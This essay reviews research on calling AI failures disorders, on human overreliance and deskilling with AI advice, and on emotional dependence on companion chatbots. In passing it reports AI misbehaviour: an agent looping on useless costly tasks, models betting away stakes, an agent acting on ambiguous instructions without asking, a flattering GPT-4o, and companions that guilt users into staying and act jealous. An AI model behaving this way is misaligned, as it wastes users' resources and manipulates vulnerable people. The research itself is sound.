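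A name for a problem can still be useful before anyone understands its cause. *M-CARE* points out that doctors first recognised AIDS from reports of unusual infections in young men who had been healthy. Similarly, engineers at two companies are more likely to notice that they have the same fault if they use the same name for it.

The main objection is that naming a disorder doesn't explain what causes it. Auto-GPT, an early AI agent, sometimes repeated useless tasks and ran up large bills, and *Psychopathia Machinalis* offers Obsessive-Computational Disorder as a possible diagnosis. But we can't tell from the name whether the agent had a strong habit, a poor grasp of outcomes or a badly written stopping rule, and each would need a different repair.

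*M-CARE* recognises this problem and tries to classify its cases by cause. It gives the example of Thomas Sydenham, a seventeenth-century physician who grouped fevers by their timing and so put malaria together with diseases that need different treatment. But *M-CARE* has little evidence about causes. Eight of its cases come from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. In one, an agent reported that it had received 76 ambiguous instructions in 30 days, asked about none of them and carried out only 54% correctly. The agent suggested that its training had taught it not to seem unsure, and *M-CARE* classifies the case on that basis.

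Only one of the 20 cases is a controlled experiment, and no independent group has replicated any of them. In that experiment, competitive instructions reduced a model's rate of cooperation in a game from 95% to 20%. The model may have been working as it should, since its instructions told it to compete.

*Psychopathia Machinalis* tested whether people could apply its disorder names consistently. Twelve volunteers read about 20 incidents and chose one of three disorders for each. On average, 83.8% of them chose the most popular answer, compared with about 48% if all twelve had chosen at random, so they shared some understanding of the names.

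However, the volunteers had to choose a disorder for every incident. One incident was a fault in trading software that lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Another was a bug that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. *Psychopathia Machinalis* defines a pathology as something beyond isolated errors and simple bugs, so the best answer to both may have been "none of these". The agreement therefore shows that people can match names to descriptions, but not that the incidents were disorders or that incidents given the same name had the same cause.

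### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A human disorder has several features, and machines share some of them more clearly than others.

| Feature of the human condition | What we find in AI systems | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Something causes a measurable change | Testers can compare a model with an identical copy as often as they like | Yes, and the evidence can be better than in people |
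| Choices fail a standard | Models keep betting in a losing game and raise their own targets | Yes, once someone has specified the standard |
| Craving | Models place bets and write about feelings, but nobody has shown that they have urges | Not established |
| A natural function fails | Training rewards a model's answers, but the answers don't keep the model alive | Not for present models |
| The condition harms its bearer | The clear harm is to users and other people | Disputed |
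| The condition belongs to one continuous life | Conversations start afresh, and many copies run at once | Only partly, since weights and stored memories can persist |

The last row makes it hard to say that a model developed a gambling addiction. A person's losses carry over from one week to the next, and the urge to win them back may too. In the slot machine experiment, every game began with a new $100 and the model's weights didn't change, so a losing streak affected its bets only while the record of that game was in its context.

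A robot that keeps learning while it works would have a more continuous history. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) predicts that such robots will acquire lasting fears, much as insects repeatedly blocked by a lid stop trying to get past it, even after it is removed. The paper denies that these fears are signs of malfunction, because avoidance used to work. But suppose a delivery robot slips in a wet corridor and still avoids it a month after the floor has dried. Its history explains why, but the robot is failing to deliver parcels, so by a functional standard it is malfunctioning.

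### What if a machine can't be harmed?

On Wakefield's harmful dysfunction account, a condition is a disorder only if it harms the person who has it. If nothing can harm a machine, no machine has a disorder, however badly it works. We could count harm to users instead, as Jeong does in one list of conditions for a model disorder. But this would depart from Wakefield's account, since he doesn't think the deaths Mary Mallon caused made her infection a disorder.

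On Boorse's account, a disease need not cause harm, but it must impair a part's contribution to survival and reproduction. Present models have no such goals for their parts to serve. Both theories therefore imply that these models don't have disorders, though for different reasons.

We do not need the word "addicted" to describe harmful behavior in an AI system. If a model gambles away a client's savings, we can say that it malfunctioned and that this harmed the client, without knowing whether the model feels anything. Calling the model addicted could also draw attention away from the people who trained it and gave it access to the money.

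Some people think that a machine might be harmed. *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018) cites a 2017 article by Ashrafian whose title asks whether artificial intelligences can suffer from mental illness. One argument for the possibility of harm is that suffering depends on how a system processes information and not on what it is made of, so a machine that processed information in the right way could suffer. Another is that anything with aims of its own is worse off when they are frustrated, whether or not it has feelings. If either argument is right, some future malfunctions could satisfy Wakefield's harm condition, though he would also require the failure of a natural function.

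It would be hard to tell whether this had happened. A model may output claims that it is suffering because its training text makes those words likely, or denials because its makers trained it to produce them. Schulz and Scheuber leave the question of harm open. We would also need to know what was being harmed. In the anxiety experiment, the thing harmed could hardly have been a single anxious conversation, because each score came from twenty separate requests.

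If machines can suffer, they could suffer without malfunctioning. Suppose a company builds a game character that begs for mercy whenever a player attacks it. If the model behind the character really suffered, it would be badly off even while doing exactly what its makers intended.

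## When does relying on AI for decisions become overreliance?

An AI system can work as well as anyone could expect and still give some wrong answers, so its users have to decide when to follow its advice. Most research on this compares their decisions with the correct answers. People overrely on AI when they accept wrong advice and underrely when they reject correct advice.

Researchers have only recently begun to measure reliance in this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 suitable studies, most published since 2023. They excluded studies that recorded only how often people agreed with the AI or changed their answers to match it.

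To see why agreement isn't enough, suppose Anna and Ben each judge the same 100 cases with help from an AI that is right in 80 of them.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 80 of 80 (100%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 5 of 20 (25%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| All advice followed | 85 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

If Anna and Ben each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that is right on 80 of them, they can both follow it 85 times and still get very different results. Anna accepts 5 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, while Ben accepts 17. Ben is as likely to follow the AI when it is wrong as when it is right, so he chooses when to follow it no better than chance. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question means giving the right one, so Anna ends up with 95 right answers and Ben with 71.

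An experiment on used-car prices shows how people can become more like Ben. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge prices with an AI that combined a car's photographs with its technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessment of each source. When the two assessments agreed, these participants followed the AI more often. But the AI was no more accurate in those cases, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time either way. The participants also became no better at telling good advice from bad. A company that measured only how often customers took its AI's advice would have counted the increase as a success.

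Some researchers also consider what people would have decided alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a decision as overreliance only if the person started with the right answer and gave it up for the AI's wrong one. If Ben would have been wrong anyway in 10 of the 17 cases where he accepted an error, he overrelied in only seven. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) applies a similar definition to teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to correct a wrong answer and gave up a right answer because of the AI 1.7% of the time, so underreliance was the more common mistake.

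The more common mistake isn't always more harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her colleagues, so her patients are no worse off than before she had the chatbot. If she accepts a wrong answer, she may give someone the wrong dose. This argument uses care without the chatbot as its baseline. By that standard, a child is no worse off if the worker ignores the chatbot's correct advice to send the child to hospital, but the child may still miss needed treatment.

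### Comparison with an ideal reasoner

Ben accepts most of the AI's errors, so he seems to rely on it too much. But if he had always followed it, he would have got 80 answers right, nine more than he did, so he also seems to rely on it too little. Guo, Wu and colleagues found the same contradiction in published research (*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, 2024). Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests underreliance, yet most of their losses can come from accepting wrong advice.

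Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person ends up with the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare the person with an ideal reasoner who sees the same case and the same answers, and knows how likely each is to be right.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 scans, and in each case exactly one of them is right. The AI is right on 90% of the 60 clear scans and 20% of the 40 blurry ones. The doctor follows the AI on 50 clear scans and 20 blurry ones, so her reliance level is 70%. Within each group, she can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

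| Quantity | Policy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow the AI, which is better overall | 62 |
| Benchmark | Follow the AI on every clear scan and no blurry one | 86 |
| Benchmark at the doctor's reliance level | Follow the AI on every clear scan and 10 blurry ones | 80 |
| Actual performance | Follow the AI on 50 clear scans and 20 blurry ones | 66 |

The ideal reasoner gets 24 more answers right than the baseline, and Guo and colleagues measure the doctor's losses as shares of this gain:

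reliance loss = (benchmark − benchmark at the person's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (86 − 80) ÷ 24 = 0.25

discrimination loss = (benchmark at the person's reliance level − actual performance) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (80 − 66) ÷ 24 ≈ 0.58

The ideal reliance level is 60%, so the doctor overrelies. But most of her loss comes from following the AI on the wrong scans. If she followed it only 60 times, with the same mix of clear and blurry scans, she would get 62 answers right instead of 66. A warning to trust the AI less could therefore make her less accurate, whereas telling her that the AI is poor at blurry scans would help.

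Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from an American law school admission test with AI help. The participants relied on the AI more than the ideal reasoner would have, but nearly all of their loss in performance came from failing to tell its good answers from its bad ones. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even the ideal reasoner gained very little from the people's opinions, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone.

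The ideal reasoner is a demanding standard. Guo and colleagues estimated its performance from the same data they used to score it, which inflates the estimate, though they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious one. The ideal reasoner also knows exactly how reliable the AI is on each kind of case. Real doctors have to learn this, and a doctor who saw her first blurry scan this morning can't be blamed for not yet knowing how reliable the AI is on blurry scans.

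### Can it be rational to accept a wrong answer?

Suppose Ben is right only 60% of the time on his own and can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. His best policy is to follow the AI every time, which gives him 80 right answers. He would then accept all its errors, which is the most overreliance possible under the usual definition.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish two ways to judge reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person had reason to expect the AI to do better than they would. Fok and Weld prefer the second. If you see the best doctor in the world and the treatment goes badly, it doesn't follow that you should have seen someone else. A person who is right 60% of the time would be foolish to overrule an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even though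 it will occasionally be wrong.

People can follow a good adviser without following it blindly. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers, who let the camera set the exposure for most pictures but often override it in snow, where they know it tends to go wrong. The doctor could likewise follow the AI on most scans but often override it on blurry ones.

She could also check the AI's answers, but checking takes time. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) accordingly gives its simulated users three options: they can do a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the answer and pay the cost of checking it. If checking catches every error, it is worth doing when

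chance of an error × cost of an error > cost of checking

Suppose an AI that plans train journeys is wrong 2% of the time, and each mistake delays the traveller by an hour. An unchecked answer then causes an average delay of 1.2 minutes, so spending five minutes checking each one would waste time. If the same AI recommended drug doses, a 2% chance of poisoning someone would easily justify a five-minute check.

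*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people overrely on AI when engaging with a task isn't worth the effort, so an explanation should help if it reduces that effort. Fok and Weld use a maze as an example. Finding a way through may take a long time, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can quickly see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations of AI advice don't make checking this easy. A program that judges whether a film review is favourable may highlight the words that influenced it most, but you would still have to read the whole review to know whether the program was right.

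The main difficulty with the strategy standard is deciding what a person had reason to expect. Someone who trusts a chatbot because it writes confidently may sincerely expect it to be right, but that shouldn't be enough to count as having a reason. We would have to ask what they could reasonably have found out about its record, which depends on the stakes and on whether the company published any figures.

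The person who saves time by not checking also isn't always the one harmed by the mistakes. Accepting a dose without checking it might be rational for a busy doctor who thinks only of her own time, but the patient would want her to check. The calculation therefore has to include the consequences for everyone affected, which makes the standard partly evaluative.

Outcomes matter even if they are a poor guide to blame. A hospital that wants to know how many patients receive a wrong diagnosis should count the AI errors that its doctors accept. But before disciplining a doctor for accepting one, it should ask whether she could have known better.

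### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

A person might be right to follow the AI in every case and still lose the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced a program that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without the program, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The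 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it probably wasn't due to chance.

The fall may not have been due to the AI either. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed time to see more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who points out that hurried or tired doctors might find fewer growths. The patients also differed between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. She adds that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, which could greatly affect how much they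 found.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. He suggests they may instead have changed their habits. If a program usually points out the growths, a doctor may get used to looking less carefully, even when it is switched off.

A Norwegian trial fits this explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a similar program, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the program. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between the doctors, this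 was about the same as at the start.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the program on other days, and that the effect may wear off once the program is removed. But their trial can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish doctors'. The less experienced doctors were still learning during their roughly two years in the trial, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

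Experiments on simpler tasks can randomly assign people to use AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems and gave some of them access to GPT-5 in a sidebar. After 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had to solve three more alone. The people who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

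In this experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people who were bad at fractions could pass this test by copying the AI's answers, so the AI group may have contained more weak participants. In a second experiment with 585 people, they based exclusions on a test everyone took before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

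Performance seemed to depend on how people used the AI. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups, although they had done about equally well on the first test.

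This is weak evidence of lost skill, since the whole session took about 15 minutes. The control group had just practised on 11 problems, while many of the AI users had not. Participants also had little reason to try hard, because their pay didn't depend on right answers.

Missed practice can still harm learning over time. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students, some of whom could use GPT-4 freely while they practised mathematics. Those with access did 48% better than the others in practice but 17% worse in an exam without GPT-4, mainly because they had failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one.

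### When is a lost skill a harm?

Someone who can no longer do a task without AI is dependent on it for that task, but we need a further reason to call the dependence harmful. Most people today can't shoe a horse, for example, and most of them are no worse off for it.

Relying on AI can be harmful because the AI may be unavailable or may fail. The Polish centres switched their program off on some days, so a patient's chance of having a growth found could depend on the date of the appointment. This was true whether the doctor had lost a skill or just fallen into a bad habit.

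The Polish figures give no sign that patients were better off overall after the program arrived, even when doctors were using it. This matters because Allan Tucker, a professor of AI whom Science Media Centre Spain also quotes, imagines someone asking who cares about the loss, as long as doctors identify more cancer. With the program, the doctors found growths in 25.3% of examinations. This was better than the 22.4% they managed without it in the same months, but not better than the 28.4% they had managed before it arrived. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance or to the change in patients.

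Another reason is that people may need the skill to check the AI. Fok and Weld point out that nobody can verify an answer without knowing something about the task. In the scan example, the doctor was right and the AI wrong on 32 blurry scans, and those patients depend on her ability to read them. If she loses that ability, she won't notice the AI's errors. She will also have a better excuse for deferring to it, because her own judgement will have got worse.

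The strategy standard has a serious weakness when we apply it to one decision at a time. Each time the doctor defers, the AI's judgment may be better than hers, yet the habit could leave her unable to judge at all. So we have to assess her whole way of working, including whether she reads enough scans alone to stay in practice, even though she will make some mistakes on those scans that the AI would have avoided.

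The problem is worse if every doctor does the same. Tucker warns that an unsupervised AI could make its mistakes on a massive scale. A hospital can cope with one doctor who can't read a blurry scan, but if no doctor can, a fault in the program might go unnoticed for years.

A skill can also matter because of what the person wants from the task. Homework is meant to teach, so a chatbot that does it for the student defeats its purpose. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet wants correct totals, and may be glad never to add up a column again. But if she enjoyed doing sums in her head and is sorry that she no longer can, she has lost something she valued, even if the spreadsheet never makes a mistake.

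## When does attachment to a chatbot become harmful dependence?

A biopsy may later show that a doctor was wrong to rely on an AI's reading of a scan, but no comparable test exists for someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. One of them felt lonely on a trip and sent her companion a photo of the place. The chatbot recommended a Hunan restaurant nearby and claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She later found the restaurant. She knew the business trip was fiction, but in that moment she no longer felt lonely.

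The recommendation was right and the story was false, but she didn't believe the story. We therefore can't tell from the reply's accuracy whether the comfort was good for her. Her feelings are better evidence, but they aren't conclusive, since users also seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew.

Nguyen and colleagues decline to set a limit on how much comfort a person may take from a chatbot, and any limit would be hard to justify. If a widower spends his evenings talking to a chatbot, we might object because he has dropped his friends, or because a company could end the relationship whenever it liked. We can't object to the number of evenings, since nobody limits how many he may spend talking to his sister. Nor can we object because he would be distressed without the chatbot, since he would also be distressed if he lost his sister.

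### What do the questionnaires measure?

Psychologists usually measure attachment with questionnaires. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) developed one called HAABI from interviews with 52 people who had emotional ties to a chatbot, then tested it on 673 Chinese users. People rate its 20 statements from 1 to 5. Some are about whether the relationship feels real, such as "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me." Others are about fear of losing the AI, confiding in it, and romance. One is about whether the user would be heartbroken if a system update left the AI unable to recognise them.

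HAABI measures closeness well. People who saw their chatbot as a tool or assistant scored 2.23 on average, compared with 3.59 for those who saw it as a confidant and 4.17 for those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative. The score is a poor measure of time spent with the chatbot, since its correlation with daily use was 0.27 among the 474 users with some emotional bond, which means daily use accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores.

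The attachment scale also does not measure harm. In the same group, people with higher scores were more likely to agree that the AI gave their lives meaning or made them more optimistic (a correlation of 0.53). This is weak evidence that such bonds are good for people, because someone devoted to a chatbot might agree with those statements even if the rest of their life was going badly. Chen and colleagues also dropped every statement that an attached user would be expected to reject, so a person who tends to agree with everything would score high on both attachment and flourishing.

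*LLM-D12* (2025), a 12-item questionnaire developed with 526 people in the UK, separates two kinds of dependence. Six items cover reliance on a language model for decisions and mental tasks, and the other six the feeling that the model is a companion. Daniel, who lets a chatbot settle his personal decisions, would probably score high on the first six. Ruth, who talks to one for five hours a day, might score high on the others. The questionnaire's developers don't take a high score on either set as proof that something is wrong.

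To sort people into healthy and unhealthy, researchers also have to choose a cut-off. For depression, they can compare questionnaire scores with clinicians' diagnoses from interviews, and choose the score that best separates people with depression from those without it. Clinicians have no agreed diagnosis of chatbot dependence, so researchers have nothing to compare the scores with. They could label the top 5% of scorers unhealthy, but that would fix the share of unhealthy users in advance. Chen and colleagues set no clinical cut-off and treat bonding as a matter of degree.

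### One word for several conditions

Researchers use the names of these conditions inconsistently. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Of the studies of "dependence", some defined it as compulsive use, some as addiction and others as overreliance, and at least four gave no definition. One study of "problematic use" defined it as dependence. The review also found that researchers' questions often didn't match the condition they had named.

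They therefore regrouped the studies according to what the questions measured, and found a different pattern for each condition. Compulsive use tended to be associated with depression, loneliness and low self-esteem. Handing over mental work was associated with academic stress and high expectations of the AI's performance. Emotional dependence was associated with loneliness, anxious attachment, and a belief that the chatbot was warm and reliable.

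These differences affect what kind of help is suitable. Suppose a university sets up a friendship scheme because a survey found that "AI dependence" is common among its students. If the survey measured whether students could finish an essay without ChatGPT, the scheme would address the wrong problem.

Almost all of the 37 studies used surveys, mostly at a single point in time, and more than half surveyed students. Such surveys can show that lonely people report more compulsive use, but not whether loneliness causes the use, the use causes loneliness, or something else causes both.

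### Is it an addiction?

Many researchers model chatbot dependence on addiction. The closest official diagnosis is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization included in ICD-11, the current version of its classification of diseases. A person with this disorder has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing or plays more despite negative consequences. The pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment in family life, work, education or another important area, and it normally has to last at least a year. Under ICD-11, playing a lot is not enough by itself for a diagnosis.

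If we replace games with chatbots in this definition, Ruth doesn't qualify, because her five hours a day don't interfere with the rest of her life. Daniel doesn't qualify either, because he uses his chatbot for only twenty minutes a day and has no trouble closing it. But he has given up control over his own decisions, which even an accurate diagnosis of addiction could miss.

Some people describe experiences much closer to the ICD-11 pattern. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* examines 334 Reddit posts and comments. According to *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* (Petrova, 2026), users wrote that chatbots dominated their thoughts, that they had tried to quit and failed, and that they were distressed when they couldn't get access. Some people who were trying to cut down dreamed about using a chatbot.

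The study found 125 cases of escapist roleplay, in which people became absorbed in fictional worlds, and 86 in which the chatbot served as a friend, therapist or lover. In another 13 cases, people asked question after question until the habit interfered with their daily tasks and left them mentally exhausted. This last group wasn't looking for emotional connection, so people can apparently lose control of their chatbot use without being attached to the chatbot.

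The methods that helped people stop also seemed to differ by type of use. Writing or drawing often worked for people who had been absorbed in roleplay, while those with a chatbot companion did best when they built friendships with people. Deleting the app had mixed results. If these users' own accounts are accurate, a single treatment for "chatbot addiction" would suit some users badly.

The posts are fairly good evidence that such cases exist, but almost no evidence of how common they are. The researchers searched for people describing their own struggles with excessive use, and took only the top three comments on each post. No clinician examined anyone.

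### The case against "ChatGPT addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, reject the idea of ChatGPT addiction. They object that researchers have reworded criteria for other addictions to fit ChatGPT, without good evidence that the people who meet them have trouble functioning. They think this risks labelling ordinary use as an illness, and could lead to stigma and unnecessary treatment.

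In 2012, Andreassen and colleagues published a Facebook addiction scale with six items: thinking about Facebook, an urge to use it more, using it to forget problems, failing to cut down, restlessness without it, and damage to work or studies. People rate how often each applies, from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often). Under the more lenient of two suggested rules, a person counts as addicted if they score at least 3 on any four items.

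Suppose we apply this rule to two chatbot users. Ruth sometimes thinks about her chatbot, wants to use it more, forgets her problems while using it and feels restless without it. She has never tried to cut down, and her work hasn't suffered. She meets four of the six criteria, so she counts as addicted. Tom thinks about his chatbot constantly, has failed to cut down many times and has lost his job because he stays up all night using it. If he doesn't meet the other three criteria, he doesn't count as addicted. The rule misclassifies both because it treats symptoms as interchangeable, whereas ICD-11 requires both loss of control and either distress or impairment.

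In *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025) use "addiction" to mean a tendency towards dependent behaviour, without applying formal diagnostic criteria. They grant that relying on ChatGPT for companionship doesn't inherently lead to addiction. But they worry that its personal replies and constant validation could make it hard to stop using, and that people might come to prefer it to human relationships, which take more effort.

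This defence is a partial concession to the critics, because most readers will assume that "addiction" means a disorder. Yankouskaya and colleagues also mention that users may become so absorbed that they lose track of time, but so may people who read novels or play the piano.

A better reply to the critics is that some users do report impairment. Nguyen and colleagues cite research that found disrupted schoolwork and sleep alongside conflict, withdrawal and relapse. The critics seem right that a high score on a reworded questionnaire doesn't show that someone is ill. A smaller group of people like Tom may still have a disorder, but researchers will need clinical interviews to find out.

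### Recording reliance and harm separately

Nguyen and colleagues ask whether reliance is compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, rather than setting a limit on hours or calling it addiction, and they record harm separately. They drew up one list of 14 behaviours linked to overreliance and another of 35 harms, then applied both to 114 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. Three to five annotators read each conversation and recorded a harm only if the text connected it to the AI, so a user who merely told the chatbot about an unhappy childhood didn't count as harmed.

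Nguyen and colleagues listed overreliance behaviours separately from harms, which let them check how often the two occurred together. If reliance had to be harmful to count as overreliance, every case would involve harm by definition. They found at least one of the behaviours in 72 conversations (63.2%) and harm in 12 (10.5%), so at least 60 conversations contained the behaviours without visible harm.

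The behaviours were also much rarer within conversations than the 63.2% figure suggests. They appeared in 1,243 of the users' 12,726 messages, or 9.8%, and five conversations accounted for 60.7% of those messages. The 72 conversations with any such behaviour had a median of four messages showing it.

Many of the behaviours aren't compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing in themselves. The most common was treating the AI as a real companion (58 conversations), as when one user asked a chatbot for a story about its "life as a spy". Users shared private details in 35 conversations, some of them among those 58. By contrast, users deferred to the AI on emotional matters in 13 conversations, claimed that it alone could meet their needs in five, and said they didn't need to talk to anyone else in five. Only one user showed compulsive return. Together, these last four behaviours appeared in at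 most 24 conversations, or 21% of the total.

The 63.2% figure therefore mostly reflects how often people treat companion chatbots as companions. Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour proves overreliance or harm, and that what matters is how the behaviours combine and recur.

The real rate of compulsive use could still be higher than it looks. Only 63 of the donors in the wider dataset supplied usable dates, and half of their histories covered no more than a few hours, which is too short to show someone returning compulsively night after night.

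### What counted as harm

The list of harms includes "dependency", which made up 19 of the 117 recorded instances, so it doesn't completely separate reliance from harm. One user got useful advice about stress from a chatbot called Psychologist and said he planned to come back for more. Nguyen and colleagues present this as an example of dependency, but most of us would be glad if a friend said the same about a good physiotherapist.

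Other cases look more worrying. One woman told her AI companion that she felt guilty for not making enough time for it. Another told a chatbot that she would hold it responsible if she broke up with her boyfriend and things went badly. Both had begun to treat the software as someone who could owe or be owed something, and the second woman seemed to be handing it a life-changing decision.

Harm can also come from a bad reply rather than too much reliance. A man told Replika he had discovered that his wife of twenty years was unfaithful, and he was furious when it responded by asking for his name. He might have been just as upset on his first day with the app, and making him less attached wouldn't have improved the reply.

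The annotators' median agreement across categories was 0.76, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, but their agreement on compulsive return was only 0.53. This shows that people can apply the categories fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that the behaviours are bad. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their list may reflect assumptions about how people ought to seek support, which could be unfair to people with few other sources of it.

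They also tested whether language models could find the behaviours automatically. The models did well enough on 12 of the 14, but missed all six examples of the other two, compulsive return and users saying they needed nobody else. Six examples are too few to show much about how well a better detector could do. But a company that installed the present ones might miss people who can't stop using a chatbot, even if it noticed those who confide in one.

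Even an excellent detector would raise many false alarms about rare behaviours. If it found all 16 claims of exclusivity in the 12,726 messages and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, it would raise about 127 false alarms, or roughly eight for every real case. That might be acceptable if the company responded only with a gentle question, but not if it locked the user out.

### A four-week trial

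Transcripts can't show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people confide in chatbots. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people were to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured participants' loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

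At first, the voice versions seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, and to report more problematic use, whatever the version or topic.

The trial can't establish that heavy use harms people. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked for longer. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether four weeks of ChatGPT left people better or worse off than they would have been without it.

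The random assignment is more informative about conversation topics. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence. This counts against the assumption that personal conversation makes people dependent. A single score for unhealthy use could also hide these effects, because a rise in loneliness and a fall in dependence could cancel out.

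Chen and Hiniker cite a more recent randomised trial by Jiang and colleagues, which found that for some groups, investing in a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with people. This is closer to what most critics of companion apps fear, but we can't tell from an average effect on a group which of its members were worse off.

### How OpenAI counts emotional reliance

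OpenAI's records let it study far more people than any outside researcher can. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

The company distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as signs that a person is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This evaluative standard is sensible in many ways. Ruth's long conversations wouldn't count as concerning under it, because the rest of her life hasn't suffered.

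However, the definition combines reliance with the harm it causes, while Nguyen and colleagues keep the two separate. It therefore can't be used to measure how often exclusive attachment causes harm. Applying it also requires information that a conversation may not reveal, since a user who has stopped seeing his friends may never mention them.

Much of the gap between 0.15% and 63.2% arises because the two figures measure different things in different samples. OpenAI counted signs of harmful attachment among all users of a general assistant in one week, many of whom only wanted help with tasks such as writing an email. Nguyen and colleagues counted any of 14 behaviours, including ordinary companionship, in conversations from apps that people use for companionship.

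OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement could change its figures significantly. The company also chose the definition and did the counting itself, which is a reason to check the figures independently.

### Companions that don't let go

When a person finds it hard to leave a chatbot, the chatbot's behavior may be as much the cause as anything about the person. Participants told Chen and Hiniker about companions that ended nearly every reply with another question, asked repeatedly for reassurance that the user loved them, and acted jealous of human partners. When one student told his chatbot that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he found himself comforting it.

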